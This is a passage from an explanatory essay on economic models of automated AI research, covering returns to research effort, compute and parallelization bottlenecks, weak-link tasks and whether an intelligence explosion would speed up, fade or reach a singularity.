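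These examples are from early 2026 or before, and in the model each new generation of AI gets further than the last, so progress would come in jumps. Cunningham and Shetty expect total progress to look smooth anyway, because developers release models often and human discoveries create new opportunities for agents. If the jumps come at regular intervals, the recent trend already includes their effect. Whether AI could keep making progress without people depends on how many improvements are just beyond its present reach. This matters most under full automation.

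The model covers only research that AI does autonomously, not AI that helps people work faster. It also assumes that improvements don't depend on each other. Cunningham and colleagues describe what happens when they do. Suppose that training has two necessary steps, each using half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, and no further improvement to that step can make the process more than twice as efficient. Some software also has a natural limit. A program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. In such areas, AI could cause a burst of progress that ends when other steps become the bottleneck.

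The steady trend may already have ended at Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary, METR carried out an investigation inside the company from August to October 2026, using internal data and staff interviews. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, although it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speedup in October, mainly by assisting researchers. The apple-picking model leaves out this assistance.

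This is compatible with Anthropic's August statement. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, it speeds up research by a factor of 1.7 or 1.8, still less than two. This is also compatible with a steady Epoch index, which tracks the best model from any company and isn't limited to the well-specified tasks where AI helps most.

A doubled pace would mean AI's help was growing faster than the difficulty of research at that point, but this might not last. In the toy calculation with effort tripling every year, a one-time doubling of effort doubles the growth rate of efficiency at first, but a year later the rate is only 20 percent above its old level. If Anthropic were still improving its models twice as fast in late 2027, a single jump in AI's usefulness could hardly explain it, and AI's contribution would probably need to be still growing.

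## Once AI systems do the research, do diminishing returns still win?

If AI systems did all AI research, the size of the workforce would no longer depend on hiring. Each improvement in AI would let a laboratory run more or better AI researchers, which would then look for the next improvement. Ideas would still get harder to find, but the workforce looking for them would grow as the technology improved. Most of the debate is about whether progress would then keep speeding up indefinitely or eventually slow down. Either way, progress could be much faster than today for a while.

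### When does progress speed itself up?

Suppose that AI systems can do every research task as well as people, and that a laboratory's stock of chips is fixed. If a better algorithm halves the computing power needed to run one AI researcher, the laboratory can run twice as many. Research effort E, which here counts only AI labor, is then proportional to the level of the technology, A:

E = kA

Substituting this into the idea production function gives:

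(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) (kA)^λ = θ k^λ A^(λ−β)

As A rises, further percentage improvements get harder, which lowers the growth rate by a factor of A^β. But the workforce also grows, which raises the growth rate by a factor of A^λ. Progress therefore speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, stays exponential if r is 1, and slows down but never stops if r is below 1.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, then 18), the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fades. If each doubling takes only 50 percent more papers than the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months,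 and efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Progress per researcher falls in both cases. The value of r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

E = kA oversimplifies the step from better algorithms to more researchers. Most estimates of r measure training efficiency, not how efficiently a trained model runs. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) say that a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes a model two to four times as efficient to run. If a laboratory used the gain only to run more copies, r measured by training efficiency might have to be as high as 2 for progress to speed up.

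A laboratory could instead use the gain to train a more capable model. Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling training efficiency would then be worth about as much as doubling the number of AI researchers twice, so an r above 0.5 would be enough. Chan and colleagues similarly point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. How many more researchers it takes to match better ones therefore matters as much as r, and there is little evidence on this.

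### A tenfold speedup in 17 months?

Chan and colleagues use the averages from Ho and Whitfill's study of three fields of AI research, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Their difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes 76 percent as long as the one before.

The calculation starts from an estimate that better software currently doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. Nine doublings, a 512-fold gain, would take about 17 months, and by then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. In the same model, efficiency becomes infinite about two months later, so something outside the model has to slow progress by then.

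A λ of 1.40 is unrealistic, as Ho and Whitfill acknowledge, because researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. If r stays the same but λ is 1, then β is 0.72 and each doubling takes 82 percent as long as the last. The tenfold speedup then takes about 23 months, or 44 months if λ is 0.5. As long as r stays the same, changing λ affects how quickly progress speeds up but can't make it slow down.

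The value of r makes a larger difference. The next table shows the same calculation for several estimates of r, with λ set to 1.

| r | Where the value comes from | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a tenfold speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Epoch AI, computer chess | 115% | Never |
| 0.96 | Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI's staff and compute | 103% | Never |
| 1.07 | Tadepalli, laboratory staff | 96% | 7.6 years |
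| 1.2 | Davidson and Houlden's median | 89% | 3.1 years |
| 1.39 | Chan and colleagues' average | 82% | 1.9 years |
| 1.89 | Ho and Whitfill, papers on language models | 72% | 1.2 years |

Published estimates are consistent with both a tenfold speedup in little more than a year and no speedup. The 0.96 estimate is also too high for a lab with a fixed stock of chips, because the return to labor alone in those data is at most 0.40.

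Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as limited. They add that all such calculations may be unreliable, because economists have tested these models on technologies and economies that grow by a few percent a year, far more slowly than AI would improve in an intelligence explosion.

The 17-month figure is cautious in one respect, though. The calculation starts at today's pace, as if AI systems had replaced human researchers without increasing the amount of research. A laboratory that could automate all its research would probably have far more AI researchers than it ever had human ones.

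### Why a fading process can still bring AI forward

Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI systems a leading developer could run as researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours of work. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million people. They consider anything from 2 million to 200 million plausible. Today's leading companies employ thousands of researchers.

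This assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need about as much computation to run as today's models. Eth and Davidson warn that the first ones might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of human thought. In that case, 10 million copies would do only as much as a few thousand people. But the computation needed would fall as efficiency improved, so a large workforce might arrive somewhat later than full automation.

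Suppose the workforce becomes 100 times as large, λ is 0.8 and β is 1. The larger workforce makes research about 40 times as fast at first, because 100^0.8 is 39.8, but progress must then slow because r is only 0.8. Each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 13 percent, so the rate halves after five doublings. The table compares this with steady progress at today's pace, again with one doubling every 4.5 months.

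| Gain in efficiency | Time at today's pace | Time with the larger workforce | Speed at the end, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 1.9 years | 25 days | 20 times |
| 1,000-fold | 3.7 years | 74 days | 10 times |
| 1 million-fold | 7.5 years | 1 year | 2.5 times |
| 100 million-fold | 10 years | 2.6 years | Same as today |

If transformative AI requires a further 1,000-fold gain after full automation, it arrives more than three years early, even though diminishing returns eventually slow progress. By the time progress has slowed to today's pace, efficiency is 100 million times higher. The date of full automation doesn't change, because the larger workforce exists only afterward.

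The times in the table are far too short because the calculation leaves out the time researchers spend waiting for experiments. If AI labor accounted for only half of the effect of research effort, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and λ were 0.6, a workforce 100 times as large would speed up research only about fourfold.

Eth and Davidson give a slower example. They assume that efficiency doubles in one month when full automation begins and that r is 0.7, so each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. Five doublings, a 32-fold gain, take about 300 days. They think this is very roughly how much the best AI systems improve in a year now, including the effects of better chips and higher spending. So once AI systems can do all AI research, progress might match today's overall pace for a year, even if it is slowing and there are no new chips.

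### How much progress could fit into one year?

Davidson and Houlden simulate what would happen after a laboratory replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They hold computing power constant to estimate how much AI would improve through software alone. Their study, like Eth and Davidson's paper, comes from Forethought, a research organization.

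The laboratory's AI systems would do 900 times as much thinking as its human researchers did, but experiments would still take computing power. Davidson and Houlden therefore expect software progress to become only 2 to 32 times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8. They based this partly on a survey of five AI researchers. The researchers' direct answers implied a tenfold speedup, while their estimates for separate sources of speedup, such as fewer bugs and better small experiments, totaled 28-fold. A simple economic model gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have made many of the easier improvements.

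Their median estimate for r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They started from the historical estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and made five large adjustments, which largely cancelled out.

| Adjustment | r afterward |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Laboratories also improve models after the initial training | 4.0 |
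| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3.0 |
| Researchers can no longer find methods suited to ever larger computers | 1.7 |
| Software gets closer to its limits before full automation | 1.2 |

Each step is partly guesswork, and several are large enough to change the answer. For example, r would be about 0.6 without the adjustment for more capable AI.

Each simulation draws a random value for each parameter from its range. In about 60 percent of simulations, at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in about 20 percent, at least ten years do. A year of progress means as much as chips and software together have recently produced in a year. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress from software alone would take six years' worth of software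 improvement.

With every parameter at its median, little of the gain comes from progress feeding on itself. Software progress starts at 8 times its previous rate and peaks at about 9 times. After seven or eight doublings of efficiency, r drops below 1 and progress slows. Efficiency doubles 26 times in the first year, equivalent to a little over three years of overall progress. If r starts at 0.8 instead of 1.2, progress slows from the beginning, but efficiency still doubles about 15 times, equivalent to almost two years of overall progress. The initial jump in research speed therefore matters a great deal whether r starts above or below 1.

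Davidson and Houlden also caution that if earlier AI systems had already made research ten times as fast, they would have used up many of the easier improvements, and the simulation would overstate how many are left. In a variant where AI's help builds up gradually over five years, the chance of fitting at least three years of progress into one is still about 60 percent. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rises to about 30 percent, but this variant also uses more optimistic values for r and for the room left to improve.

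### How far could software improve?

Software can't improve forever. For example, no program could make a pocket calculator match a human expert. As Chan and colleagues note, r must therefore drop below 1 eventually, though nobody knows when.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could become between a million (10^6) and 10 quadrillion (10^16) times more efficient after full automation. They start with the human brain, which they estimate performs the equivalent of about 10^24 computing operations in 30 years of learning. They assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes about 10^28 operations, or 10,000 times as many. Because both figures are uncertain, they allow for a gap of 100-fold to a million-fold.

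They expect a further gain of 10,000-fold to 10 billion-fold beyond human learning. The brain has around 100 trillion connections but, at one observation a second, takes in only about a billion observations in 30 years. If the brain followed the same rules as language models, a system with more data and fewer connections could learn as much with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. Human experts also spend most of their time on things unrelated to their field, and brain cells exchange signals slowly. Combining all such factors gave an upper figure of 100 trillion-fold, which they reduced because some may overlap.

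The estimate supports the claim that human-level AI is unlikely to be near the limit, but it is much weaker evidence that AI researchers could find the improvements. The largest gain Davidson and Houlden cite from past data is about 100-fold in three years, and a laboratory might need enormous experiments to go much further.

How r falls as software approaches its limit also matters. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. Starting from the median of 1.2, r falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit. If r instead stayed near its starting value until software was close to the limit, acceleration would last much longer. Davidson and Houlden say their assumption could easily be wrong in either direction.

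### Does faster and faster growth end in a singularity?

In the simple model, any r above 1 eventually leads to infinite growth at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this depends on the particular form of the equation. He writes it as:

dA/dt = k A^r

Ord's r is an exponent equal to 1 + λ − β, not the ratio λ/β. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but they usually differ. If λ is 1 and β is 0.72, the ratio is 1.39 and Ord's r is 1.28. With Chan and colleagues' original values, both are about 1.39 because β is close to 1.

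Ord considers what happens if the right-hand side is A log(A) instead of a power of A. The growth rate still rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes any exponential, but it remains finite at every date. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of A, for instance because they learned a little from each other's work. Ord admits that this is a narrow case, which duplicated work or ideas becoming harder to find could easily rule out.

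A more general obstacle to a singularity is that improvements arrive in steps, because an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time. If every cycle takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and 52 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. A singularity requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time, so the cycles have to keep getting shorter without limit, and quickly enough that their total length stays finite.

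Ord illustrates this with Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model. Suppose computers double in speed after two years and AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so computers become infinitely fast after four years. If a doubling could never take less than six months, speed would eventually double every six months.

Ord thinks this kind of limit is likely. Some cycles are already short, since an AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but Ord expects these rewrites to stop yielding improvements if the underlying model stays the same. Cycles that improve the initial training method take months. He therefore finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortened the research cycle, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off near a ceiling.

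Ruling out a singularity gives little reason to expect transformative AI later. Ord points out that if AI made all AI research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would happen every year, with no change in the shape of the curve. His argument against a singularity matters more for forecasts that extrapolate an acceleration. If monthly growth rose from 10 to 20 and then 30 percent and continued in this pattern, it would stay finite at every date, though a forecaster might conclude that a singularity was coming.

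### What if only part of each gain is passed on?

The condition that r must exceed 1 assumes that every improvement reaches the AI systems doing the research. Some might fail safety tests or wait months for review. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, allows for this with a "reproduction number," similar to the one that tells epidemiologists whether an outbreak will grow:

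R = χa / σ

Here, a measures how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, and χ is the share of that effect that survives the development process. The denominator σ measures how fast research gets harder. Small gains lead to larger ones in later cycles if R is above 1, but their effects die out if R is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration has a closely related form.

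In the simple model of full automation, a equals λ and σ equals β, so R is r multiplied by χ. With Chan and colleagues' average r of 1.39, R would fall below 1 if more than 28 percent of the effect were lost between one generation of AI and the next. A laboratory's procedures therefore directly affect whether progress accelerates. People could remain involved without making χ low if they checked and adopted improvements efficiently.

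R doesn't measure how fast AI is improving. In Burtsev's basic model, extra staff or computing power can speed up progress without changing R, so AI could advance quickly while R is below 1, and R could pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration. The length of the development cycle also limits how fast gains can build up, because a small advantage can grow at most R-fold per cycle, even with unlimited research capacity. With an R of 1.39 and a six-month cycle, the advantage would take about a year to double.

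The acceleration in this model ends on its own, as it does in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. As AI nears the limit of a given approach, σ rises toward infinity and R falls toward zero. A new approach could move the limit and start the acceleration again.

Burtsev also considers several laboratories that learn from each other. Suppose two identical laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each gains 0.4 from the other's improvements. Progress would fade at either one in isolation, but together they have an R of 1.1. Someone who studies only one company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry. We can't use the model to determine whether this is happening, because nobody has yet made the measurements of χ, a and σ that it requires.

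### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people only under implausible assumptions about growth. Good ideas become harder to find, so a process that depends on a long series of them should slow down. He adds that bottlenecks and physical limits would hold progress back, and that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources used to produce it.

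Progress wouldn't necessarily fade just because research gets harder. Research productivity in computer chips fell 18-fold, yet r was about 5, assuming λ is 1. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips, the kind used in AI, though they think these may be somewhat too high. If AI software had returns like these, and AI systems did all the research, progress would speed up even as each researcher became less productive.

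Thorstad's argument is much stronger if AI software resembles the wider economy, where r is about 0.3. Eth and Davidson's best guess for r in AI software is between 1 and 4, but it falls to between 0.5 and 2 once they allow for a fixed stock of chips. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, so the lower range leaves open whether diminishing returns win.

His point about intelligence depends partly on how one measures intelligence. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in Elo ratings but exponential gains in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because, as Ord explains, an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength. Returns therefore look sharply diminishing only on the Elo scale. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence in general.

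This reply is limited, because measuring progress on a different scale doesn't make an AI system more useful. Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep adding as much capability as it has in recent years. If later doublings added less, the simulated "years of progress" would overstate what AI could do.

The skeptical case is therefore strongest against a singularity, which Ord also considers unlikely. To show that automated research wouldn't bring transformative AI forward, a skeptic would also have to argue that the initial speedup would be small. In Davidson and Houlden's model, if full automation only doubles the speed of software progress and r starts at 0.8, the first year brings about 1.7 years' worth of software improvement. If the laboratory gets no new chips, that amounts to 0.8 years of overall AI progress, slightly less than the one year it would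 have made at the old pace with its computing power still growing.

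## What if computing power or time is scarcer than researchers?

The size of the initial speedup depends on what research needs besides researchers. Suppose a laboratory's chips can test 100 ideas a week. If AI systems multiply its research staff by 100, it can choose those ideas more carefully and learn more from each result, but it can still test only 100 a week. This limit would hold back progress even if good ideas were as easy to find as ever. Time could limit research in the same way, and so could the number of people if AI can't do some research tasks.

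### A hundred times more researchers

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. (It is unrelated to the σ in Burtsev's model.) If computing power becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will use about σ percent more computing power per researcher. The two inputs replace each other easily when σ is above 1, but when it is below 1, adding more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

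The standard formula combines labor L and experiment compute C into research effort E:

E = (½ C^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The halves give both inputs equal weight, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Let L and C both equal 1 today, then multiply labor by 100 and leave compute unchanged. If substitution is easy, with σ at 2, ρ is ½ and research effort rises about 30-fold:

E = (½ + ½ × 10)² = 30.25

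If substitution is poor, with σ at ½, ρ is −1 and research effort doesn't quite double:

E = 1 / (½ + ½ × 1/100) = 1.98

The same AI workforce therefore makes research either 30 times or only twice as fast, assuming λ is 1. The table adds intermediate values and larger workforces.

| σ | 100 times the labor | 10,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |
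| 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Whenever σ is below 1, research has a maximum speed that adding researchers cannot raise. That maximum is still faster than today's research, and it rises in proportion to the number of chips the laboratory has. But if growth in total compute slows, as it probably will, a low σ means that AI researchers can do little to make up for it.

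### What do the laboratories' own choices suggest?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for AI research from how laboratories responded to changing prices. They had only 27 yearly observations, covering DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024.

Whitfill and Wu first show how much depends on the value of σ. If σ is above 1, fully automated research speeds itself up as long as r is above 1, the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labor's weight has to exceed 1, so with a weight of one third, r would have to be above 3. If σ is below 1, progress keeps accelerating only if β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI, which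 they consider fairly implausible.

Over the period studied, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, yet laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on it. Buyers usually do this when one input can replace another, because they switch to the cheaper one. The estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make AI researchers a good replacement for compute.

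The second estimate counts experiments instead of computing power. It assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as a laboratory's biggest training runs, so the number a laboratory can run is its research compute divided by its training compute. Each computation became cheaper, but frontier training runs grew so much that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. The same shift in spending now looks like laboratories paying more and more for something they can't do without. This version puts σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

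The disagreement is therefore about whether experiments must grow with frontier models. If they must, better algorithms don't solve the problem either, because they make experiments and frontier training runs more efficient by the same proportion.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 compute given earlier implies a much higher ratio. A higher ratio wouldn't affect σ if it stayed constant, but a change in the ratio over time would. The second estimate is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a fixed ratio means that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes.

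The first estimate uses somewhat better data, but if it were correct, accounting for training compute shouldn't have changed the result so drastically. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed and think settling the question will take more data.

### Could AI researchers learn enough from small experiments?

Tom Davidson considers the compute bottleneck the best objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), he responds to an Epoch AI argument that uses an estimate of σ from American manufacturing, about 0.7. That value implies that AI progress could reach at most roughly six times its present speed. Other estimates from the wider economy imply limits between 2 and 100 times that speed.

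Davidson's most direct reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for research experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. This reply fails if only frontier-sized experiments are informative, so Davidson adds that AI researchers might learn to predict large-scale results from smaller and smaller tests. If tests at a thousandth of the frontier scale were reliable, the compute for one full-sized experiment would be enough for a thousand small ones.

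A one-time gain of this kind would speed up research but wouldn't keep it accelerating. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a fixed ability to extrapolate multiplies the number of experiments by a constant, which doesn't change the condition for an explosion; extrapolation would have to keep improving to do that. Developers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, but there is little evidence on how far this can go.

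He also points out that over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run considerably fewer frontier-sized experiments. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is a good but not decisive argument against an extremely low σ, since part of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from the larger training runs themselves.

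Davidson also gives three reasons why estimates from factories may not apply to AI research. First, the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold in the factory data, whereas AI could raise it by many orders of magnitude. Second, the estimates cover changes in the number of workers, but not in how smart they are or how fast they think. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median respondent guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Third, companies can replace capital with labor more easily over long periods, because they have time to reorganize production. A factory might take years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize a laboratory in days or weeks.

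Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software improvements could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. He thinks the difference between the two ends of his range matters little until AI labor is around 100,000 times the human contribution. It seems to matter sooner than that, because in the formula above, a thousandfold increase in labor makes research 32 times as fast if σ is 1, but only 10 times as fast if it is 0.83.

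A commenter on Davidson's post objected that the formula's ceilings depend on where the calculation starts. If it started from a laboratory with today's chips but only one slow researcher, a low σ would imply that adding researchers could never make progress more than a few times faster. That is absurd, because real laboratories already far exceed that limit. The ceilings in the table also assume that labor and compute matter equally now. If compute has a weight of two thirds, as in some estimates of r, the ceiling at a σ of 0.71 falls from 5.7 to 2.8.

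### Can millions of researchers work at once?

Even with plenty of chips, a laboratory might struggle to use an enormous workforce. But in the idea production function, doubling the workforce always multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, whether the laboratory starts with a thousand researchers or a billion. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right, because no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would need several rounds of finding, building and testing improvements.

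Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology." It includes whatever helps researchers divide a problem into separate tasks, coordinate the work and combine the results. Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on one project, are an example. In his model, either the researchers and their resources or the parallelization technology limits effective research effort, whichever is scarcer.

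Because of this, a model that fits past data perfectly could still fail for millions of AI researchers. Suppose a laboratory grows from 1,000 to 2,000 researchers and its progress speeds up by 41 percent, so that λ is 0.5. At that λ, 10 million researchers would make progress 100 times as fast as the original 1,000. But if the laboratory's methods can use only 50,000 researchers at once, progress would be only seven times as fast. The data from the growth to 2,000 researchers would be the same in both cases. Trammell thinks methods of coordination have usually kept up with research workforces in the past, so the historical record contains little evidence of where the limit is.

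He sees two reasons why AI research can't be done entirely in parallel. One is that some steps have to wait for others. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but each experiment finishes sooner only if the chips are faster or the method changes. Frontier training runs can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest that laboratories could get around these delays by repeatedly improving one model after its initial training, though they have no direct evidence on how much the delays would slow progress.

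The other reason is coordination. A million AI researchers need plans that don't overlap, and they have to learn from each other's results. Trammell expects coordination to improve greatly, but only once, when copies of one model take over from people. But the copies would also share biases, which would be a disadvantage. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to make AI teams more diverse eventually.

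An early experiment suggests that coordination among AI agents matters, and that research can improve it. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), teams of agents tried to speed up programs that run on graphics chips. Across seven combinations of task and model, agents that shared their findings and had specialized roles produced programs that took 1.9 to 27.5 percent less time to run than those from agents working independently. They also did better than agents that shared findings without specialized roles. These results don't show how large a team could become before extra agents stopped helping.

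The effect of full automation depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps pace with the growing workforce, the usual models still apply. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, though less quickly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing lasting acceleration. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably cause a technological explosion, but he considers forecasts of its timing incomplete unless they account for the rate at which parallelization improves, which hardly anyone has studied.

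### What about the tasks AI can't do?

Until research is fully automated, people are the scarce input for some tasks. Economists call such tasks weak links, because poor performance at one of them holds back the whole process. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how much the weak links limit progress. The effect can therefore differ greatly between fields such as software design and cancer treatment.

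*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) illustrates the extreme case. It assumes that 90 percent of scientific work is routine and 10 percent consists of insights that have to come one after another, so AI can make science at most ten times as fast. The paper uses this limit to explain an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. But under the paper's assumptions, that century of progress would take at least ten years, and 19 if AI made the routine work only ten times as fast.

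Tadepalli builds a less rigid version for AI research. He points out that the standard idea production function implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model instead divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do. It works almost the same way as one Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) used to study AI's effect on economic growth.

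If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and people concentrate on the rest, unlimited AI labor can multiply research capacity by at most:

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how well more output from one task can make up for less from another. When σ is 0, it can't at all, and automating 90 percent of tasks gives at most a tenfold speedup, as in *The Novelty Bottleneck*. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, which allows much larger speedups.

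| Tasks AI can do | Ceiling with unlimited AI labor | Capacity with AI labor equal to 100 times the human staff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.9 times | 5.5 times |
| 80% | 62 times | 32 times |
| 90% | 366 times | 68 times |
| 99% | 134,000 times | 101 times |

When half of the tasks are automated, more AI labor is almost useless, and the laboratory needs AI that can do more kinds of work. When 99 percent are automated, the remaining human tasks hardly slow progress, and the laboratory needs more AI labor instead. A lasting acceleration therefore requires AI to take over new tasks and become cheaper to run, both quickly enough.

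Tadepalli estimates the returns to research effort separately for these two kinds of progress. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both to be above 1. He estimates 3.45 for taking over new tasks, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, as reported earlier. The efficiency value is the lower of the two in 80 percent of his simulations, and self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49 percent of the simulations.

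This makes hard-to-automate tasks look like a smaller obstacle than the cost of running AI researchers, but the evidence is indirect. The first value comes from METR's time horizons, so it uses a task's length to measure how hard the task is to automate. A short task that requires unusual judgment could remain unautomated for much longer than the estimate implies. The model also assumes that the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking at a steady rate as AI improves. It leaves out experiment compute, so the 49 percent would be too high if experiments were a serious bottleneck.

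*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in a whole economy if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will be automated last, or how much they would slow the rest.

### Does friction grow with scale?

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects several of these limits to get worse together. In *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 Interconnects critique of *AI 2027*, he argues that each improvement matters less as AI systems become more complicated. GPT-4 was a single trained model, but ChatGPT now also relies on search, memory and tools for running code, so a change to one part affects a smaller share of the whole. Lambert compares this to the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that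 progress in understanding intelligence would make further progress harder.

He also thinks AI research is too messy for AI agents to speed up by optimizing scores. Researchers spend much of their time looking through data and following hunches. For example, while developing a model called Tülu 3, Lambert and his colleagues found that a small dataset for teaching it to follow instructions also improved its math and reasoning, which he calls a lucky find. Because compute is so scarce, he also doubts that laboratories would let AI researchers freely spend billions of dollars' worth of it. They would use most of it for improvements they already know will work.

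A commenter replied that *AI 2027* allows for much of this. It forecasts a 25-fold speedup only once AI is better than people at the whole job of research, including the messy parts. It assumes that human researchers, working without AI's help, would need about five years to get there from AI that can do all the coding. So the disagreement is about how long that step takes and how much faster research becomes afterward.

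Some of Lambert's evidence is now outdated. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was better than experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed, at least in some situations. The sharp rise in OpenAI's use of research compute for AI coding also weakens his point about scarce chips. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails at some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

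Data may become a bottleneck too. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support the present pace of progress. Developers can replace some of it by training models on their own successful attempts at problems, but this works best where a computer can check the answer, as in math and coding. In fields such as biology, AI may have to wait for slow and expensive real-world experiments.

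### How could researchers tell a bottleneck from harder ideas?

These limits all reduce progress per researcher, so economists could easily mistake them for a high β. Suppose that β is 0, meaning that ideas aren't getting harder to find. A laboratory expands its staff 100-fold but keeps the same amount of compute for experiments. If σ is ½, its progress doubles and its progress per researcher falls 50-fold. An economist who counted only staff would record a steeper decline than the 41-fold fall that Bloom and colleagues found for the US economy.

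A forecaster who blamed harder ideas for a slowdown caused by a shortage of compute would expect too little from additional chips. New data centers can relieve that shortage, but they can't bring back easy discoveries that researchers have already made. The forecaster might also fail to anticipate a further slowdown when the supply of chips grew more slowly.

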